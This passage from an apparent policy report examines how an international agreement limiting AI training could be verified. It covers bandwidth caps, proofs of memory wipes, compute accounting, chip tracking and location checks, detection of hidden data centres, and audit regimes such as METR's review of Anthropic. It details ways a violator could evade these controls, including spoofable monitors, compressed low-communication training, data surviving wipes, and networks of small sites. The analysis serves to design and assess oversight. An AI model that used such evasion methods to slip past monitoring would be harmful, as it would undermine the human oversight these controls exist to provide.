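These results led to two alarms, one for traffic above 1 megabyte a second and another for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. The alarms caught both kinds of training, but the limits leave little room for image services. An image service that averaged 700 kilobytes a second for an hour would move 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm without doing any training.

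The experiment is decent evidence that the traffic differs, but the monitoring was not secure. The counting program ran on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A four-chip test is also not very representative of a production service, which may spread one model over dozens of chips. The tests left out other lawful uses, such as weather simulation and the experiments that take up much of a laboratory's computing power.

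Amodo Design has built a version that uses separate hardware. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its prototype limits the traffic of each compute tray (one drawer of a rack) with a data processing unit, a network card that has its own processor. That processor is itself a complicated chip, so rival states would again need a way to trust it.

### What the cap costs lawful users

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers would need a couple of weeks to install a software monitor. Loading models would be a larger burden, because the cap slows weights as much as gradients. Under Scher and Thiergart's lower cap, loading Llama would take about 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first check that the weights are approved.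 The link from that server could be one-way to prevent its use for training, which needs fast traffic in both directions.

Some operators also move the stored context of a conversation from one rack to another. They would have to either rewrite their software to avoid this or group a few racks behind one cap.

Video is harder to accommodate. Generating it uses little bandwidth because chips take so long to produce each clip, but a system that watches video takes in far more data. If an hour of video takes up a gigabyte, 10 megabytes a second is enough for only 36 live streams per rack. That could be too few for AI agents that follow a computer screen or control robots. Raising the cap on incoming data for these agents would also let a violator bring in new weights faster. Scher and Thiergart suggest setting separate caps for incoming and outgoing data, limiting many groups of chips to text,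 and supervising the rest more closely.

### Training that communicates less

Some developers want to train one model across distant data centres, so researchers have worked for years to reduce the traffic between them. The best-known method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies share their overall changes. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, sharing every 500 steps worked about as well as sharing at every step for a model with 150 million weights, but less well for one with 1.1 billion. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without hurting the result.

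Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator could share changes 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Training Llama would then need a bandwidth of 13.1 megabytes a second. Their cap of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow the run about a hundredfold, but a cap of 10 megabytes a second would make it only about 30 percent longer. A cap high enough for today's racks may therefore do little to slow a training method that communicates this efficiently.

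Training a larger model requires sending more data. The training run for Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, shared weight changes every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If that worked for a trillion weights and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its changes at 10 megabytes a second, making training about ten times slower. But the Covenant-72B run used only 20 copies of the model, and there is little evidence about how well such methods work with the thousands of copies a frontier run might need.

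The low-communication run in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. It still set off the alarm, but a hard cap on bandwidth would have been less effective against it. At 1 megabyte a second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to transfer, while 100 gigabytes would take just over a day.

A violator could also give each group of chips different layers of the model, so that only activations have to pass between groups. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with 100-fold compression, this setup would process about 1,250 tokens a second under their cap, compared with 2.6 million a second in Llama's training.

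A bandwidth cap also does little to limit rollouts, which take up most of the computing when a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Their text passes through the cap as easily as any other answer. The resulting changes to the model's weights may also be small. An adapter with ten million two-byte weights takes up 20 megabytes, which can be sent in two seconds under a cap of 10 megabytes per second.

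### Wiping memory and proving it

A rack behind a cap can still train a model by itself and accumulate progress for weeks, a problem that worsens as racks grow. Regular wipes would erase this progress, and the operator would then reload only approved models.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a proof of secure erasure, which is a way to verify a memory wipe without trusting the prover's hardware. The prover fills the memory with random-looking numbers that the verifier can calculate. The verifier asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A prover that kept other data in those locations cannot answer in time.

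Amodo Design has the machine generate the numbers, because a rack holds about 500 terabytes and the verifier would need two to three hours to send that much over a 400-gigabit link. The method comes from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, by Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues. The verifier sends a short seed, which the machine hashes to make the first numbers. The machine then makes each later number by hashing several earlier ones.

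A cheater might keep its secret data and recompute a missing number when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, the machine stores only numbers that take a long time to reconstruct. The processor in Amodo Design's test could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and reconstructing one stored number took at least 65,536.

A cheating prover could use a second machine to hold the data or work out the answers. Bursuc and colleagues note that most software-based protocols therefore assume the prover is isolated. In a data centre, the prover would have to wipe all connected machines and disks at the same time, because otherwise it could move data from one to another.

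The chance of finding hidden data follows the same formula as the chance of finding a bad record. If 0.1 percent of the memory holds hidden data, 3,000 random challenges have a 95 percent chance of finding it. But 0.1 percent of 500 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, enough for a large model. To have the same chance of finding one hidden gigabyte, the verifier would need about 1.5 million challenges and would have to calculate the correct answer to each one. Amodo Design has not yet published an estimate of how long the challenges would take.

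### What Amodo Design's first test found

Amodo Design first wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with all of an attached drive. The firm then measured the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and extrapolated the results to a tray of newer GB200 chips.

Wiping a GB200 tray would take about 24 hours with its disks and about 43 minutes without them, though both times are projections. The disks take so long because drives slow down sharply when a computer fills them completely. The firm's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160. The firm had to correct its first published results because they left out part of the security requirement.

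A wipe can never clear all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. Amodo Design thinks a minimal system could keep the uncleared part below one gigabyte. Disks may leave much more, because they contain spare space that the computer cannot normally reach but that a prover might use if it controlled the drives' internal software. By one reading of the firm's estimates, more than 100 terabytes could survive across a full rack. Keeping disks outside the racks would solve both this problem and the delay. The racks could then reload their models from a shared store of approved weights.

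Memory-erasure protocols are at a very early stage. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reported the first empirical analysis of these protocols, which their designers intended for cheap connected devices.

A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 percent of a lawful operator's working time, plus the time needed to reload models and rebuild the context of open conversations. A 24-hour wipe every other day would take up half. Cankaya expects that a verification system must cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, to be politically and commercially acceptable. Only the version without disks could come close to that.

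### How a cap and a wipe work together

Just after a wipe, a rack contains approved models and whatever survived. Any other data from outside has to arrive through the cap. Let R be the memory left unwiped, B the cap on incoming data and T the time since the last wipe. The rack can then hold no more outside data than

R + BT

With 1 gigabyte left unwiped, a cap of 10 megabytes a second and a wipe every 24 hours, the limit is 1 + 864 = 865 gigabytes. The table gives BT for other choices and the share of working time a 43-minute wipe would take.

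| Cap per second | Wipe every 6 hours | Every 24 hours | Every 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kilobytes | 2.7 GB | 10.8 GB | 32.4 GB |
| 1 megabyte | 21.6 GB | 86.4 GB | 259 GB |
| 10 megabytes | 216 GB | 864 GB | 2,592 GB |
| Working time lost | 12% | 3% | 1% |

With the 10-megabyte cap on incoming data and a daily wipe, the rack could never receive all of an unapproved one-terabyte model. It can still produce new data by training its own copy, but the next wipe erases any results it hasn't already sent out, and the cap on outgoing data limits how much it can send.

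Wiping also makes low-communication training harder. A single compressed update may get through the bandwidth cap in under an hour, but a wipe returns the rack to the approved model, so the rack then needs all the changes this training has made so far. Those changes affect nearly every weight. For a trillion weights at one byte each, they take 28 hours to arrive, which is longer than the day between wipes.

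Better compression would weaken this defence. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that the changes might need only about one bit per weight, although the model might then need retraining. Sending them would then take about three and a half hours at 10 megabytes a second, leaving most of the day for training, compared with 35 hours at 1 megabyte a second. The parties would therefore probably want the lower cap, even though it leaves less room for images and video.

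The limit is also useless if R is large, because a rack with 100 terabytes of unwiped disk space can store everything needed. Small adapters fit within any row of the table.

A cap also lets racks take turns being offline. Without one, the prover could move data to a neighbouring rack during a wipe and copy it back at full speed. The cap limits the returning data to BT.

### Accounting for the remaining capacity

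A machine that stays within the cap and passes every wipe could still run an undeclared job beside a declared one. Resource accounting would leave little computing capacity for the undeclared job. The prover lists everything its chips did, the verifier reruns a sample of that work, and the two sides compare the declared work with the machines' total capacity.

Memory is the simpler resource to account for. Suppose a machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, of which model A takes up 600 and open conversations take up 350. The prover could fill the remaining 50 gigabytes with numbers and answer the verifier's challenges about them while model A is running, which would leave almost no space for a hidden model.

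Computation is harder to account for because chips rarely work at full capacity. Scher and Thiergart use illustrative figures of 40 percent of capacity for training and 20 percent for inference. Inference uses less partly because a chip generating an answer spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. An honest operator's declared jobs might therefore account for only a fifth of the calculations its chips could have done. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* discusses whether owners could use cryptography to prove that a chip did little besides an allowed computation, which would help close this gap.

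The operator could also fill the idle capacity with dummy calculations that the verifier can check. These would use electricity and might slow the real work. It is an open question whether any operator could account for 99 percent of a chip's arithmetic this way without making inference many times slower. Exact re-execution also helps, but less. Cankaya would have operators record batch sizes, which leaves less room for undeclared requests inside declared jobs.

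Even a small share of unexplained computing capacity matters at a large site. If declared jobs account for 95 percent of what 100,000 chips could do, the remainder equals the capacity of 5,000 chips. In Shavit's example, a forbidden training run takes 314 chips a year, so 5,000 chips could finish it in about 23 days. A cap would make this capacity much less useful if the verifier accounts for each rack separately, because the prover could then use only a small part of each rack for undeclared work, and those parts could not exchange gradients quickly.

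Even complete accounts would not expose a developer that generates rollouts on declared chips and calculates the model updates on hidden ones.

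## Finding data centres that were never declared

A verifier receives no hashes from a hidden data centre and sends it no challenges. Even perfect audits of every declared site would not reveal it, and they would give a determined cheater a reason to build one.

A verifier can find violations at a declared site sooner by making more checks a day, but to find a hidden site it has to wait for a lead, such as a missing shipment or a worried engineer, and then confirm it. Nobody has measured how often good leads arrive, but suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance of getting one each month. It would wait 20 months on average, and would have only about a 16 percent chance of getting a lead before a 100-day training run ended.

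Even a small hidden share of the world's AI computing power could matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. One percent of that is 200,000, twice the size of the 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Because so few factories make advanced chips, a verifier can try to account for every chip they produce. It counts the chips that left the factories and subtracts those that are in declared data centres, in storage or scrapped to find how many are missing. This method can reveal a diversion before the hidden site starts work, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and it is only as fast as the parties' stocktaking.

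Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites came to only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

A counting error of 1 percent would hide 200,000 chips, and an owner can always claim that some broke. A factory can also record the right number of chips but the wrong customer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If a state makes its own chips, inspectors would have to count them at its factories.

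Chip smuggling in violation of US export controls offers some evidence of how much such records miss. In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. It estimated total smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

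Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging two estimates. One adds up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes is 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

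Even the cases that come to light can take a long time to do so. US prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million, made by the American company Supermicro, reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment was public by April 2026. Detection through trade records can be even slower. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS searched transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million that had passed through South-East Asia. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and some of the more valuable ones listed no weight or freight cost.

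Investigators can work faster when they already suspect a shipment. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion. A tracker is useful only until somebody finds it or unpacks the chips.

### Registering the chips that already exist

Millions of chips were sold before anyone thought of tracking them for a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states register these chips. Their draft agreement, written at MIRI, would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would exceed this threshold by accident.

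The threshold fits the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s can together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take five years to reach the limit.

The register would identify owners who declare that they have chips, and perhaps those whose sales records contradict their declarations, but it would miss anyone who bought chips through a front company and declared nothing.

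Public information would not be enough to find every undeclared data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public data on more than 500 systems and estimates that they make up only 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputers. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that police and intelligence agencies also search for chips, using supply-chain records, power data and inspections.

A US rule of 16 November 2026 already counts chips across linked sites, but for a narrower purpose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. That amount equals about 758 H100s by the conversion in MIRI's draft, which is 47 times the draft's threshold.

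### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A regulator can also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the regulator has a server in nearby Singapore. The server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through glass fibre, which slows light by a third.

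A cheater can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion could also cause the delay. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

The method can check a chip's location almost immediately if the chip is switched on and connected. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. If a chip stops replying, the regulator has a reason to investigate but doesn't know where the chip is. Moving a chip from a declared building to a hidden one 20 kilometres away would add only about 0.2 milliseconds to the reply time, so the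 method is much better at detecting exports to a forbidden country than at finding a secret site within a permitted one.

Someone with physical access might also extract the chip's key and install the key in a computer near the server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

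In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways to track chips in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Judging each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, they rated a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, above video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in. They concluded that this system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warned that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

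IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* earlier estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors, which probably explains part of the difference in cost. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale, and having an independent third party run the servers.

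Nvidia has built optional chip-location software and shown it privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's internet regulator has asked the company whether such features could be used as back doors, which Nvidia denies. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version.

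### Power, heat and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, which can photograph its construction, cooling equipment and power lines. Infrared sensors can also detect its heat. Construction usually takes months, so analysts may notice a site before it opens if they look in the right place.

An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the 314 chips in Shavit's example of a forbidden year-long training run need only about 440 kilowatts, as much as a few hundred American homes. A site that small would rarely stand out in power data.

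A cheater could also put a larger site inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, build it underground, or generate its own power. Electricity companies' records might reveal an unexplained customer within a month or two, but a state sponsoring the violation could falsify the records.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies might recruit an employee or intercept messages about a hidden site. These sources can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph often can't. Agencies could learn of the site on the first day or never, and good security and deliberate deception make their work harder. An agency may also be unwilling to publish evidence that would expose its source.

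Interviews with AI researchers are more regular. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for a verifier to keep track of many of them. The verifier could ask where they work and investigate those who disappear or whose accounts conflict. If interviews were annual, a researcher could work on a secret project for up to a year before the next one. A state could also coach its researchers or train new ones unknown to the verifier.

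Whistleblowers may come forward sooner if they expect protection and a reward. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a US bill that would reward people who report chip smuggling, modelled on a programme for reporting securities fraud. Such a law is less help to an engineer whose country treats reporting as treason.

The chance that an insider exposes an undeclared data centre depends heavily on how many insiders there are. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 63 percent with 100 insiders and 10 percent with ten. In practice, these chances would not be independent, because a state would choose loyal insiders and tell most of them little.

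### Networks of small sites

A violator could connect many small data centres over the internet instead of building one large one. MIRI's draft already forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on the same job, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network.

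MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a further limit to make such networks more expensive. A site would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the original computing threshold, a site could have 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, without registering. The memory limit would reduce that number to 16.

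Each site needs enough memory to hold its own copy of the model during training. At ten bytes per weight for the weights and optimizer state, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 128 billion weights. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an ordinary one-gigabit connection could send an update for a model that size in about 28 seconds, so slow connections alone might not prevent the training. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would then need to exchange data much more often.

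MIRI simulated such networks by extrapolating from published experiments. It found that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit all of the network's tens of thousands of sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, since one whistleblower or one inspected site might lead to the rest.

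That argument is much weaker for a smaller violation. Ten sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $5 million and could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in six months, if they lost little time to communication between sites. A few trusted technicians could maintain them.

### How much computing power might stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power China could hide in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It estimated that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently.

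The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 percent of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. The table shows what these shares would mean for that stock and for the recent stock of 20 million. The times are for a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit, with the chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

| Hidden share | Of 20 million H100-equivalents | Time for the run | Of 200 million | Time for the run |
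|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 146 days | 200,000 | 15 days |
| 0.75% | 150,000 | 19 days | 1.5 million | 2 days |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 10 days | 2.8 million | 1 day |

The estimate covers only the diversion of chips, and the verifier might still find the site later. The project's members think the verifier would probably find a site with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. They also argue that a secret AI effort would progress slowly because it would have so much less computing power than everyone else. A critic replied that the absolute amount matters too, since 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to build a dangerous system. This objection is stronger if algorithms keep improving, because the same hidden chips could then do more each year.

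The range also depends on good enforcement. Epoch AI's lowest figure for chips smuggled into China, 290,000, is about 1.4 percent of the recent world stock, which is the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, because the smuggling took several years and many of the chips may be in data centres that China would declare under an agreement. Still, the comparison suggests that keeping the hidden share near 0.1 percent would require much better tracking than the United States has managed so far.

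The hidden share also affects how strict the rules at declared sites need to be. If 0.1 percent of the world's computing power is hidden, slowing forbidden training at declared sites more than a thousandfold gains little, because the hidden chips could already do about as much forbidden training as declared sites slowed that far.

### Two covert weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began expanding its germ weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments received a detailed account of the programme only in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to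 Britain.

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow came to light much sooner. Iran began building it inside a mountain in about 2006 or 2007, and the American, British and French governments exposed it in September 2009, about two years before it started enriching uranium.

A large data centre resembles Fordow more than Biopreparat because it needs a lot of construction and specialised equipment from a few suppliers. A network of small sites is closer to Biopreparat, whose laboratories could pass for civilian ones. But a delay that was acceptable at Fordow might be far too long for AI. In 2024, xAI turned an empty factory into a working data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months. If a hidden site were built that quickly and then used to train a model for 100 days, training could finish well under a year after construction began, and the owner could copy the weights elsewhere before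 inspectors arrived.

Both cases are known only because somebody discovered them. A programme that stayed secret would not appear in the historical record, so known detection times probably understate the real ones. For the same reason, Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures does not rule out undetected ones.

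## Who runs the audits and what follows an alarm

A mismatched hash or a missing chip is only a lead. Somebody has to ask the operator for an explanation, decide whether to believe it, and act if the explanation is false. What an auditor can do depends largely on where its authority comes from. The table shows the usual position under three arrangements.

| | Private auditor | National regulator | Rival state or treaty body |
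|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the audited company, sometimes donors | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Each state for its own inspectors, or all members jointly |
| Who grants access | The company, by contract | The law | The host state, under the treaty |
| What the auditor may disclose | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever confidentiality law allows | An agreed minimum, such as a yes or no |
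| Who can compel an answer | Nobody, unless a law backs the audit | The regulator, through fines and courts | Nobody directly, though other states can apply pressure or leave the treaty |

Regulators have the most leverage over companies, because courts can reach a company's assets and customers. The European Commission, for example, can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its turnover. No court can enforce such a penalty against a great power that breaks the rules itself or protects a violator.

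The arrangements can also work together. In Daley's design, described in War on the Rocks, national law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare narrow reports from these records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

### Keeping a paid auditor independent

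A company that hires its own auditor can drop one that finds too much. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. It also proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company, requiring a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the company, and publishing the terms of each engagement.

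Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that this limit might be unworkable, because an auditor with six equal clients and no other business would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what counts as a good reason.

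### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests of one system through its interface, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems and training runs, any deliberate concealment |
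| 2: moderate | At least months. Partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years. Full access to all models, authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs if the compute accounts are adequate | Tampered chips or monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
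| 4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The two lower levels are not enough to verify a rule that a data centre may serve approved models but not train new ones. An auditor could spend months testing model A and never learn of a training job on the next row of racks. Network taps, re-execution and compute accounting matter mainly at levels 3 and 4.

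Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought large investments might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they were very unsure of both dates. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest of these costs is trivial compared with that of a frontier data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

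Auditors would state the model version and safeguards each conclusion was based on, and the conclusion would lapse if these changed materially. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit, and an oversight body would receive the full, unredacted report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A 2026 review at Anthropic shows how much access a private body can get by invitation. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. METR discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. This is a weaker tie than a fee, but METR could hardly do its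 job without the access.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but was very unsure of that figure.

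Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch republished in German, the agreement allowed METR to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

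Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but an outsider cannot test it when the audited company decides what to remove. Sending the full version to an oversight body, as level 3 requires, would keep the secrets from competitors and still let somebody check the reasoning.

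METR still criticised Anthropic under this arrangement. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

The decision to act on any of this belonged to Anthropic, and METR could not force it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In his statement, McCandlish promised only that the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against that policy.

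The assessment's length and access resemble those of a level 2 audit of a single question. It did not test compliance, and it probably would not have exposed a determined deception, since Anthropic supplied the data. It also depended on trusting people with secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. Those rules limit what one careless or disloyal employee could reveal. A rival government would instead want an audit environment with isolated machines and one-bit answers.

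### American pledges and bills

No US federal law yet requires frontier developers to undergo such a review. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that "super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

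Each company promised to find an independent external auditor or evaluator. Under the full text of the promise, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog, thezvi, the auditor would assess whether the company's own controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. These cover hazards such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could truthfully report that they all worked even if the company were running a training job that no outsider knew about.

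NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mowshowitz expects the companies to comply anyway, because the promises are so basic.

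At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

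In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Senate leaders that Congress must make audits mandatory and independent. The coalition argued in its letter, published by ARI (2026), that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required frontier developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, says the government would license these organisations, let them compete, and revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Competition might improve the methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier, so the model's success would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences.

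*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not by itself reveal a model that a company trained and used only internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which comes closest to the continuous access of level 3.

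### From a failed check to a finding

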